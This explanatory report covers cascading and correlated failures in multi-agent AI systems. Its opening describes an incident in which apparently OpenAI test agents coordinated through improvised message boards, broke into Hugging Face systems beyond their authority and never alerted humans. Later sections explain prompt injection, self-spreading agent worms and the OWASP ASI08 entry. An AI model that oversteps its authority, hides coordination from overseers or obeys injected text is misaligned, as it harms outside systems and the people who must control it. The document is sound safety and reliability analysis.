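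Many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment as the coordinators, so it is unclear whether the group needed its coordinators to function. The agents had also found little that would help anyone trick the scorer, so those that remained had less reason to continue. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but do not know what it was. Agents were still taking data from Hugging Face when the company shut them out on 13 July, and by then a different agent had become an important coordinator.

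### How much of the incident was emergent

The attack was not strictly emergent, because a reviewer would find mistakes by individual agents. The instructions allowed each agent to use only the specified weakness, and agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were going beyond their task. One wrote about attacking outside systems: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

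The agents' achievements are a better candidate for emergence than their misconduct. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. OpenAI concludes that pooling work across runs let the agents achieve much more than any one of them might have alone.

Nobody has tested this by giving the same total budget to agents that could not communicate. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, cites results from Anthropic in which groups of agents found about as many security weaknesses as separate agents that used the same number of tokens. Anderson expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where speed matters and one agent's discovery can help another decide where to look. The outside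 investigators also note that the group never found a general way past the scorer it imagined, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

The experiments on the scorer are the strongest evidence of a group ability. A single agent, however capable, could not have benefited from them, because it had to stop running before the useful information appeared.

It is harder to judge whether the group also made its members behave worse. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent paused because it considered an action on Hugging Face's systems unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. But agents could also restrain each other through the board. When one proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and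 the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed the idea had made the breakthrough against Hugging Face that the attack depended on.

Anderson cautions against putting too much weight on peer pressure, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Those that found it may therefore have been unusually willing to accept one another's excuses. This selection might also explain why none of them alerted a human. The investigators searched the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered doing so.

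In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) applies research on how people organise themselves in disasters to the incident, and asks separately whether a group coordinates well, whether its beliefs are accurate, and whether it stays within its authority. The agents coordinated well enough to keep research going for days, but they relied on a false belief about the scorer and went far beyond their authority. Only the coordination required a group, since a single agent could have misread how OpenAI scored the tasks and decided to cheat.

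The incident was also a cascade in more than one engineering sense. Methods and credentials spread as information. On 4 July, before the attack, heavy use by agents had caused a load failure that took down the shared service. The failure then crossed from OpenAI to Hugging Face. In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, OpenAI's failure to contain its agents became an external fault for Hugging Face, whose own weaknesses let that fault do harm.

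Few people would have predicted these details. Before the investigation, Cotra assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and wanted to steal the answers to their tasks (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). The general danger was less surprising, because researchers had warned in 2025 that groups of agents might develop dangerous abilities or goals that no single member had.

### A conventional explanation

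An engineer could explain much of the incident without appealing to emergence. OpenAI placed agents in separate sandboxes but connected them all to a service not designed to hide each user's activity from the others. It gave the agents impossible tasks, removed some of the usual safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, and did not monitor their reasoning during these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

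People also missed several warnings. OpenAI says in late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert linked it to agents using the shared service as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, but the leaders handling the response did not realise how significant the board was. Hopkins blamed a similar communication failure for the Three Mile Island accident.

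This explanation accounts well for how the agents could meet, but less well for what happened after the repair. The race condition at AWS could not adapt when the company switched off the faulty Planner and Enactors, but OpenAI's agents found another way to communicate. Within a day of the tests resuming on 7 July, agents were exchanging messages through different features of the rebuilt service. Wijk and colleagues found several channels besides the main board, including some outside OpenAI.

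The tendency to look for such channels probably came from training, so a repair that closes one channel does not remove it. OpenAI trains some models to work together through an official tool, and believes that they generalised from this to improvised channels. Serious cases of unauthorised communication became much more common over the course of one of the training runs behind the main model.

OpenAI says the incident resulted from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The attack may have been rare, but the message boards were less so, as OpenAI's agents had been making them since May. Anderson adds that agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs at the UK AI Security Institute.

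### Whether a test of one agent would have revealed the risk

A good test of a single agent would probably have revealed the agents' willingness to cheat. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reproduced parts of the incident and found that agents attempted to cheat in nearly every run. The test would have needed an impossible task and a large reasoning budget, since agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to end up on the board. It would also have needed the right harness and instructions. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's harness and instructions could make its agents more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym.

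It is also easy to get agents to take the first step towards forming a group. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), one line of configuration listing a shared message board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, agents contacted others much more often after the researchers added a sentence saying the agents had been trained to collaborate. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) finds that agents can coordinate through a shared store even if nobody tells them it is shared. Biologists call this kind of coordination stigmergy. Termites, for example, build nests by responding to the traces other termites leave, without exchanging messages.

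A tester could have learned more from a single agent by showing it a board of invented messages. This might have revealed how readily the agent joins an attack that others have started, or treats a stranger's "GO" as permission. But the tester would have had to think of the messages first. Anderson argues that tests of single agents cannot show how a group will develop or what it will be able to do. The mailboxes and the experiments on the scorer support this, because both depended on agents responding over many hours to what others had just done.

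The number of agents matters too. Suppose one agent in a thousand would start a message board if it got stuck. A test of 100 isolated agents would have about a 90% chance of missing this behavior. Among 20,000 agents, about 20 would start a board, and one board can be enough because the other agents only have to find it.

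## Failures with a common cause

A common-cause failure occurs when several components fail because they share a weakness or a disturbance, rather than because one failure causes the next, as in a cascade. The agents that attacked Hugging Face influenced one another through messages, but about 95% of them also ran on the same model, so some of their shared behaviour may have come from the model rather than the message board.

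A cascade and a common-cause failure can look identical in a log. Suppose the third agent, which checks the payments, approves 9,000 euros for the Toronto invoice. The log shows two agents reading the dollar sign as US dollars, one shortly after the other. The checker may have taken that reading from the first agent's summary, which would be a cascade, or it may have misread the invoice by itself because it runs on the same model. The two failures need different repairs. To find out which one occurred, an engineer can give the checker the invoice without the summary, repeating the test several times because the checker's output varies.

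| Repair | If the mistake spread through the summary | If both agents misread the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the summary from the checker | Works | Does nothing |
| Run the checker on a different model | May fail, because the new model can also believe the summary | Works if the new model reads the sign differently |
| Ask the supplier which currency it meant | Works | Works |

Agents can share a cause of failure and influence one another at the same time. Reid and colleagues use the term "false consensus" for agents that agree on a wrong conclusion, and attribute it to a shared base model and to agents moving towards what the others seem to think. The shared cause can also lie outside the model. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* studies trading agents that look up some of the same documents before they decide.

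Whether a failure counts as common-cause or cascading also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. When a model provider has an outage, the agents of many companies stop at the same time. The outage is a common cause if the provider is outside the system, but it starts a cascade from a hub if the provider is counted as a component.

### The beta factor

Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of wrong payments. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% of wrong payments get past all three (0.1³). If all three instead share a fifth of their misses, those shared misses let through 2% of wrong payments, and chance overlap among the other misses adds about 0.05%. The total is about twenty times higher than with independent misses.

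This is the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause common to all the components. Karl Fleming, an engineer at the reactor company General Atomic, proposed it in 1974. Nuclear plants rely on spare pumps and generators, and a single flood or maintenance mistake can disable all of them. If each of n components fails with probability q, the chance that they all fail is roughly

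βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ.

| Checkers, each missing 10% | All miss if independent | All miss if β = 5% | All miss if β = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

Adding checkers cannot reduce the miss rate below βq. With β at 20%, a fourth and fifth checker would prevent almost no further misses, while reducing β to 5% would cut misses by about three quarters.

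The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause affects every component or none. It also requires a value for β, which for many years software engineers often assumed was close to zero.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the best-known test of that assumption.

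Nine students at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California each wrote a program, from the same specification, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already passed several million tests.

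Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults affected more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact mathematics this makes no difference, but with limited precision it sometimes gives the wrong answer. Programs from different universities shared faults, although nobody had copied anyone else's work. The version written by the programmer with the most real-time experience shared several faults with other programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

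The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avižienis, first author of the vocabulary of faults, errors and failures, had promoted N-version programming. He and three former students objected that the experiment had used casual methods and too little testing, and pointed to their own experiment, in which programs rarely contained identical faults. About five years after first presenting the results, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that programs can fail on the same input without containing identical faults, and that their critics had never tested for independence. A NASA team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had tested for independence in an experiment with 20 programs and had also rejected it.

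Independence did not survive the dispute, but voting did.

| Arrangement | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One program, on average | 700 |
| Majority of three, measured | 40 |
| Majority of three, if failures were independent | About 1 |

Voting made the system roughly 18 times as reliable. This was a useful gain, but an engineer who assumed the versions failed independently would have expected an improvement of more than 600 times. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem and did not claim that N-version programming fails.

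### How often language models share mistakes

The other objection to N-version programming was cost, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) points out that language models have weakened this objection by making programs cheap to write. Asking five models the same question is cheaper still, but whether it helps depends on how often the models fail together.

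*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

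A mistake in the answer key can distort such figures, because it makes every model that answers correctly look wrong in the same way. The figures also leave out how often two models fail on the same question, which matters just as much in a vote.

The same paper simulates 20 firms that each use a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). With language models, about 20% got none. Some may have been poor candidates whom any sensible firm would reject, so the difference may not all be error.

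Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation between two judges' errors, r, into a number of independent votes:

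effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)r].

With k = 9 judges and r = 0.39, the panel is equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more such judges could not raise that above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. People also share blind spots, but to a lesser degree, and human annotators provided the equivalent of 5.8 independent votes on the same items.

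These judges are much less capable than today's best models, but a December 2026 study by Wei and colleagues found something similar with newer ones. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. Together they agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would, and they left out at least a third of the weaknesses that people noticed.

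Averaging repeated answers from one model removes only part of its error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The random differences between repeated answers were almost perfectly independent, so averaging removed them. Each model's typical error on a question remained, and these errors had a correlation of about 0.65 between models, on measures that limit the effect of extreme values. Errors were not noticeably more alike within a model family than across families, so using models from different families does not guarantee different errors.

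Majority votes can be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often selected a wrong answer. The comparison slightly favors the single model, because a user needs questions with known answers to find out which model is best.

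### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

Most of these studies measure how similar two models are, which does not determine how often a whole panel fails. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of errors, and any two of them both miss 1%, as they would if they were independent. The share of errors that all three miss could still be anywhere from 0% to 1%.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) recommends directly counting the questions that every model gets wrong, because no method of voting or choosing which model to trust can answer those correctly. On the mathematics problems in MATH-500, all the models tested failed on the same 5.2% of questions. On a test of 130 graduate-level science questions, each question was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models. How much combining models can help therefore varies greatly with the task, so operators have to measure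 it on their own tasks.

### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) claims far greater benefits from voting. Its system splits a task into small actions, gives each action to five agents, groups similar answers and picks from the largest group. If the vote is close, it adds agents, up to thirteen. The paper reports that agents with a 5% error rate can meet the Six Sigma manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million in this way.

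According to the paper's appendix, the researchers calculated the figure with the binomial formula, which assumes that the agents err independently. They did not count actual errors. (For thirteen agents, the formula actually gives about 1.0 per million.) To show by testing, with 95% confidence, that the system met the standard, they would have needed about 880,000 actions without an error.

Yet the paper also reports that errors were correlated, and includes a theorem for correlated errors. The theorem has the same form as the beta-factor model, with the correlation in place of β. Using the paper's reported correlations in the theorem gives very different results.

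| Thirteen agents, each wrong 5% of the time | Errors per million actions |
|---|---|
| Same model (correlation 0.42) | 21,000 |
| Same model with more random sampling (0.18) | 9,000 |
| Different model families (0.08) | 4,000 |
| Independent | 1 |

The paper dismisses the problem because of an algebra error. It calculates that the system can tolerate a correlation of 0.99, but the formula gives one minus the tolerable correlation. For thirteen agents, the true limit is about 0.00005.

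The rule for adding agents responds only to disagreement, so it does nothing when the first agents confidently agree on a wrong answer. Even if errors were independent, at least four of the first five agents would be wrong in about 30 cases per million. If those agents gave the same wrong answer, the system would accept it and never call the others.

Reducing errors from 50,000 per million to 4,000 would still be useful. But voting cannot correct a mistake that all the agents share, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge. They observed such failures on ambiguous tasks, and the Toronto invoice is an ambiguous task. The broader problem predates language models. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when a system must be extremely reliable, no feasible experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions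 of a program fail independently.

### When voters read one another's answers

Agents that start with different opinions can come to agree by talking to each other. This is a cascade, but like a common cause, it destroys the independence that a vote relies on.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated a famous experiment on how songs become hits, using 168,480 agents running on 13 models. Each agent chose four of 48 new songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents could see how many earlier agents had recommended each song. Each model had eight separate populations that saw only these counts and eight that also saw the songs in order of popularity.

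When agents saw the counts, songs that were already popular became more popular, and different songs won in different populations. In nearly every model, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than did its appeal to agents who had chosen alone. On average, populations that saw only the counts moved about nine times as far from independent judgement as people had under the same condition in the original experiment. When a ranking was also shown, they moved about four times as far as people had. Reasoning models were less susceptible, and GPT-5 came close to the human level.

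The comparison with the original study is rough, because people in that study heard the music and downloaded it. There is also no correct answer about which song is best, so the experiment is evidence of herding but not of herding towards an error.

In *POIROT* (2026), agents vote on which of them caused a failed run, either independently or after reading one another's assessments, and their votes can be checked against correct answers. Reading the assessments made unanimous votes more common in every test. Accuracy fell by 49 percentage points for two of the three models on one benchmark but rose by about two points on another, so unanimity was a poor guide to whether the agents were right.

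Agents often seem to go along with one another in real work. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* classified 3,211 failed runs and found premature consensus, in which agents settled on an answer without checking it, in 1,913 of them. In 1,053 runs, agents treated agreement itself as a reason for confidence or followed the others. Sycophancy was rare, but group failures seem more common than its rarity alone would suggest.

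Larger models are less likely to adopt a wrong majority answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), small models did so about 28% of the time and large ones about 7%. When two of the seven other agents dissented, the large models' rate fell to about 4%, but small models mostly kept giving the wrong answer until the dissenters were close to a majority.

Discussion can also help. Zou (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied more than 10,000 groups and found that exchanging messages made them more accurate on mathematics questions, because agents with the correct answer influenced the others most. But Bertalanič and Fortuna, in *The Cost of Consensus*, found that debating copies of one model often did worse on hard benchmarks than a single model working alone. One possible explanation for the difference is that an agent can check a mathematical argument once another agent presents it, as long as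 the problem is not too hard for it. Mixing models may also help. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, small biases grew into a shared one during debate, but using different kinds of agent weakened the effect.

As an easy precaution, the operator can record every agent's vote before any discussion. If the agents disagreed at first and then became unanimous, a person can look at what changed their votes.

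### When a different model is worth its cost

Choosing models for their differences improves a vote, but usually only slightly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared diverse groups of models with equally capable groups on ten benchmarks. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten and more correct answers on nine. They gave 2.6 more correct answers per hundred on graduate-level science questions, but only 0.2 more on school mathematics.

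Those groups were equally capable, but an operator often has to accept a weaker model to get a different one. Agents that share a model also share its strengths, so if one model reads invoices much better than the rest, two agents that use it will usually both be right. The value of a second checker depends on how many of the errors missed by the first it catches.

Suppose the company's best checker misses 50 of 1,000 wrong payments. A second copy of it catches 20 of those 50. A different model is worse overall but catches 25 of them. It also stops 2% of correct payments for review, while the copy stops 0.5%. On 100,000 correct payments, that means 1,500 more reviews to catch five more mistakes. If each mistake costs 3,000 euros, as the one with the Toronto invoice did, the different model is worth choosing only if a review costs less than 10 euros.

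Using different models is therefore worthwhile when mistakes are expensive or irreversible, when reviews are cheap, and when tests on the company's own invoices show that the models miss different things. It helps little if every model misses the same cases because the information needed to catch them isn't there. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, concludes that a discussion among similar models is a weaker check than running the code or doing the physical experiment. For the payment agents, the equivalent would be using an ordinary program to look up which currency the supplier has used before, or emailing Toronto.

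## What changes when an attacker starts the failure

The company in the last example chose its second checker by counting the ordinary mistakes it caught. But a fraudster would keep trying invoices until one got past both checkers. A reliability figure measures how often a system fails on the inputs that happen to arrive, so it can mislead badly when an attacker chooses the inputs.

### One input in a million

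Suppose one invoice in a million triggers a flaw that makes the payment agents pay the wrong account. If the company receives 200 invoices a day, the first wrong payment will happen after almost 14 years on average. A test on 10,000 random invoices would miss the flaw 99% of the time.

Suppose a fraudster runs a copy of the same agents and tries 100 invoices a second. Even with random guesses, finding an invoice that triggers the flaw takes a little under three hours on average. After that, every invoice the fraudster sends triggers it.

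Fixing most flaws therefore does more against accidents than against attacks. If the agents had ten such flaws and the company fixed nine, accidents would happen a tenth as often, but the fraudster would still find the remaining flaw in just under three hours, instead of about 17 minutes.

Variation between runs also helps the attacker, who needs only one success. An agent that resists a malicious message 95% of the time has about a 5% chance of resisting it 60 times in a row (0.95⁶⁰). This is the same calculation as pass^k, where k is now the number of attempts the attacker chooses to make.

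Ordinary software tests mostly check that features work, so vulnerable code can pass them. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines such silent failures in agent systems and finds that the risk of exploitation was highest where a defence was present but inadequate, rather than missing.

Security tests can in turn miss accidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events. In 81 of them, a generative AI system acted and somebody suffered real harm. Of those 81, 44 were attacks and 34 had no attacker. The counts depend on what people choose to publish, so they don't give failure rates, and the researchers' employer sells security products for agents. But the counts show a gap in InjecAgent, a benchmark whose 1,054 cases all contain an attacker's instruction. An agent could pass every case and still delete a live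 database unprompted, as a coding agent on Replit reportedly did in July 2025.

Results may not even carry over from one safety benchmark to another. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four benchmarks covering harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in data, and misaligned goals. Agreement between the four rankings of the models was 0.10, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and four unrelated rankings would average 0.25.

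### Losing a hub by accident or by attack

An attacker can also choose which component to hit. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared networks whose nodes had similar numbers of links with networks in which a few hubs had far more links than the rest. They removed nodes either at random or starting with the most connected, and measured the average length of the shortest path between the remaining nodes.

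| Network | Nodes removed | Paths after random losses | Paths after losing the most connected nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without hubs | 5% | Longer | About the same as after random losses |
| Simulated, with hubs | 5% | Unchanged | Twice as long |
| Map of the internet with 6,209 nodes | 2.5% | Unchanged | More than three times as long |

Most nodes in a network with hubs have only one or two links, so a random loss usually hits a node that few paths pass through. But the internet map began to fall apart once it had lost about 3% of its nodes, when those were the best-connected ones. This breakup happens even if no load shifts. In Motter and Lai's cascades, described earlier, load does shift, and it adds to the damage by overloading the nodes that remain.

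The same reasoning applies to ten agents in a star, where one hub assigns tasks to nine workers. If an agent stops at random, nine times out of ten it is a worker, and the hub can give its job to another worker. An attacker who can reach the hub will stop the hub instead, leaving all nine workers waiting for tasks.

A hijacked hub can be worse than one that has stopped working. The review *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* notes that this research considers only the shape of a network after nodes or links disappear, not its dynamics. People soon notice when a hub stops, but a hijacked hub keeps assigning work, and the worker agents have little reason to reject its instructions. When Xie and colleagues planted false claims in hubs, the claims reached every agent.

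A hub is a natural place to check the workers' output, but an attacker who controls the hub also controls the check.

### Components that give conflicting information

Engineers call a fault Byzantine if the faulty component may do anything, including sending conflicting information to different parts of the system. For example, a hijacked agent might send the payment agent a message that a supplier is owed 9,000 euros and send the ledger agent a figure of 6,000. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals besieging a city who try to agree on a plan by messenger when some of them are traitors.

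They require that all loyal participants follow the same order, and that if the sender of the order is loyal, they follow the order it sent. With ordinary messages, three participants cannot guarantee this if one is a traitor. Suppose a hub sends "pay" or "hold" to agents A and B, which then compare what they heard:

1. A hears "pay" from the hub, but B reports hearing "hold". Either B or the hub is lying, and A cannot tell which.
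2. If B is lying, the hub is loyal and A must pay. Since A cannot rule this out, it must always pay in this situation.
3. By the same reasoning, B must hold whenever it hears "hold" from the hub, whatever A reports.
4. A lying hub can therefore send "pay" to A and "hold" to B, and the two loyal agents will do different things.

Adding a fourth participant solves the problem. The hub now sends its order to three agents, each agent forwards the order it received to the other two, and each follows the majority. If one agent lies, each of the other two has two true reports out of three. If the hub lies, the three loyal agents compare the same three reports and reach the same decision.

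Tolerating f traitors generally requires at least 3f + 1 participants. The number of messages in Lamport and colleagues' basic method grows much faster than that as f increases.

| Traitors tolerated | Participants needed | Messages to agree on one order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 156 |
| 3 | 10 | 3,609 |

The guarantee holds only if every message arrives intact, the receiver knows who sent it, and a missing message can be detected. Loyal participants must also carry out the method correctly, and there must be no more than f traitors.

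A limit on the number of traitors gives less protection when the agents are copies of one model. Suppose a malicious message has a 10% chance of turning any given agent into a traitor. If the agents were independent, the message would turn two or more out of four about 5% of the time, and three or more out of seven about 3% of the time, so larger groups would be safer. But if the agents are copies and the message turns either all of them or none, the group fails 10% of the time, whatever its size. An attacker who searches for a better message can raise that chance towards 100%. Using different models helps only if the same message does not work on all of them, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

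Even a loyal language model might fail to follow the method, for example by miscounting the reports. Operators can avoid this by having the harness count them.

Digital signatures remove the need for 3f + 1 participants, because a traitor can no longer misreport what someone else said. Lamport and colleagues show that with unforgeable messages, the problem is solvable for any number of traitors. But a signature only proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it. If hidden text in an invoice has misled the first payment agent, its summary is wrong even though it is signed. Loyal agents can also agree on something false, since agents that all read the same forged invoice will agree to pay it.

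### Instructions hidden in data

Attackers can mislead agents in this way because a language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. Its operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of an invoice can all influence what it writes next. A conventional program, by contrast, can send a command and a customer's text to a database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

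Prompt injection means putting text into this sequence to change what the model does. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text where the agent will read it, such as in a web page, an email or another agent's message, instead of talking to the agent directly. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything in it. Kumar and colleagues classify this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

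Developers train models to put their operator's instructions above text from other sources. This makes an attack less likely to work, but the model still receives both through the same channel. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports that models still tend to give too much weight to instructions that come late in the sequence and resemble a direct request. It also reports that reading can be more dangerous than writing in such systems, contrary to a usual assumption about protecting data from tampering. A company that lets an agent read everything but change very little may therefore still be exposed if the agent can send messages.

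### Messages that agents pass on

A message injected into one agent can spread if it influences what that agent writes to others. The first agent includes the malicious text, or text with the same effect, in its output, and the next agent to read that output may do the same. This doesn't require a conventional bug in any agent, because agents are supposed to pass on information.

Conventional software had self-spreading programs, called worms, long before language models existed. One of them, the Morris worm, disrupted the internet in 1988. In 2024, an experiment named Morris II showed that a self-copying message could spread between AI email assistants. The same year, *Prompt Infection*, by Lee and Tiwari, showed that malicious instructions could pass directly from one model to another within a group of agents. Both were early demonstrations, and Morris II used simplified assistants.

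*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-spreading attack on OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents on personal computers and connecting them to messaging services. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. The researchers used the real software on isolated networks, with five models.

The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. When it arrived through a third-party add-on, it succeeded in 82% of trials, and none of the five models reliably resisted attacks by that route. A single message could start an infection, which then spread through as many as five further steps without the researchers' help. The infection weakened as it spread, mainly because the models reworded the text. A version adapted to Hermes Agent, a separately developed system, had similar success.

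In the branching model from the section on cascades, whether an outbreak grows depends on how many other agents each infected agent reaches. If the 63% rate applied at every step, an infected agent that reached one other agent would cause 0.63 new infections on average, and the outbreak would die out. If it reached two, it would cause 1.26, and the outbreak could keep growing. The true rate probably falls as the text degrades, so these figures are only a rough guide.

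OpenClaw's existing sandbox, which restricts what an agent can do to the computer it runs on, stopped the attack completely. But Zhang and colleagues examined public configurations and found none that enabled the controls needed to break the cycle.

### How OWASP defines cascading failures

The best-known list of security risks for agents is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025). The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, released it on 9 December 2025. The eighth entry, ASI08, is "Cascading Failures".

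*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by one of the list's leaders, defines ASI08 as a single fault or malicious event that "propagates across interlinked agents, amplifying harm through chained autonomous actions". According to SC Media, the final document describes how an initial defect grows to affect the whole system. Other entries cover how these failures can start, as the payment agents illustrate.

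| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden text in an invoice redirects the first agent |
| ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The company installs a malicious tool for reading invoices |
| ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning | False bank details enter the agents' stored notes |
| ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | A forged summary reaches the second agent |
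| ASI08, Cascading Failures | Any of these, or an honest mistake, spreads and does more harm at each step |

ASI08 therefore covers accidents as well as attacks. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a security agent that mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, or receives a false alert from an attacker. Other agents trust the alert and shut down parts of the network, so the company's own defences cause the outage.

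*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, OWASP's launch statement (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), names a real incident or exploit for six of the ten entries, but not for ASI08, cascading failures. At the time, there was less evidence of agents failing this way in practice than there was for most of the list.

Henderson and Nagpal's *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, a September 2025 working draft of the entry, lists three differences from traditional failures. Agents act on one another's decisions without a person approving each step, plans based on bad data can persist after someone corrects the data, and agents can connect to new tools while running. The first two also occur in conventional software. At AWS, no person approved the deletion of DynamoDB's addresses, and the backlog continued after the repair. The third is more likely to be a real difference, because conventional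 programs rarely connect to new tools on their own.

### Whether ASI08 names a vulnerability

A critic could object that a cascade is what happens after somebody exploits a vulnerability, not a vulnerability itself, so ASI08 doesn't belong in the same list as poisoned memory or forged messages.

OWASP's own documents partly support the critic. Version 0.8 of OWASP's scoring system for agent risks calls cascading failures a vulnerability and defines them as starting with a security compromise. Yet its examples include false statements that spread by accident, and agents that together cause harm although each follows safe instructions. Sotiropoulos's presentation describes the start of ASI08 in almost the same words it uses for memory poisoning, though this may be a copying mistake.

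The overlap also makes incidents hard to count. Kumar and colleagues matched 451 of their records to the Top 10, and 350 needed more than one entry, so adding up the entries would count many incidents more than once. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) says OWASP's lists turn research into testable categories but are hard to translate into specific controls.

The objection is weaker if one asks why a failure spreads, because each component it harms must have its own vulnerability. Henderson and Nagpal list such weaknesses as unvalidated messages, blind trust in other agents' output, and a lack of fail-safes as the root causes of cascades. An operator can fix all of these without knowing how the first agent will go wrong. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) similarly treats cascading failure as a pattern of persistence, propagation and amplification rather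 than an isolated flaw in memory, planning or execution.

ASI08 is therefore a poor category for sorting incidents but a useful reminder for designers. A team that addressed only the other entries might work hard to keep malicious text out but never consider what the second payment agent would do if some got through.

### Defences that help with both, and defences that conflict

Limiting what an agent can do helps against both mistakes and attacks. For example, the payment agents might be allowed to pay only suppliers already on file, and no more than 10,000 euros a day. As long as ordinary software enforces those limits, they hold however the agents go wrong. Many other measures work differently against attacks than against mistakes.

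| Measure | Against accidents | Against attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Holding payments for a day | Gives people time to notice a mistake | Gives people time to notice a fraud, unless it looks routine |
| Signing messages between agents | Does nothing about honest mistakes | Stops forgeries, but not messages from a hijacked agent |
| Retrying after a failure | Overcomes temporary faults | Gives the attacker more attempts |
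| Making the model deterministic | Lets engineers replay a failure | Lets the attacker rehearse on a copy and get the same result |
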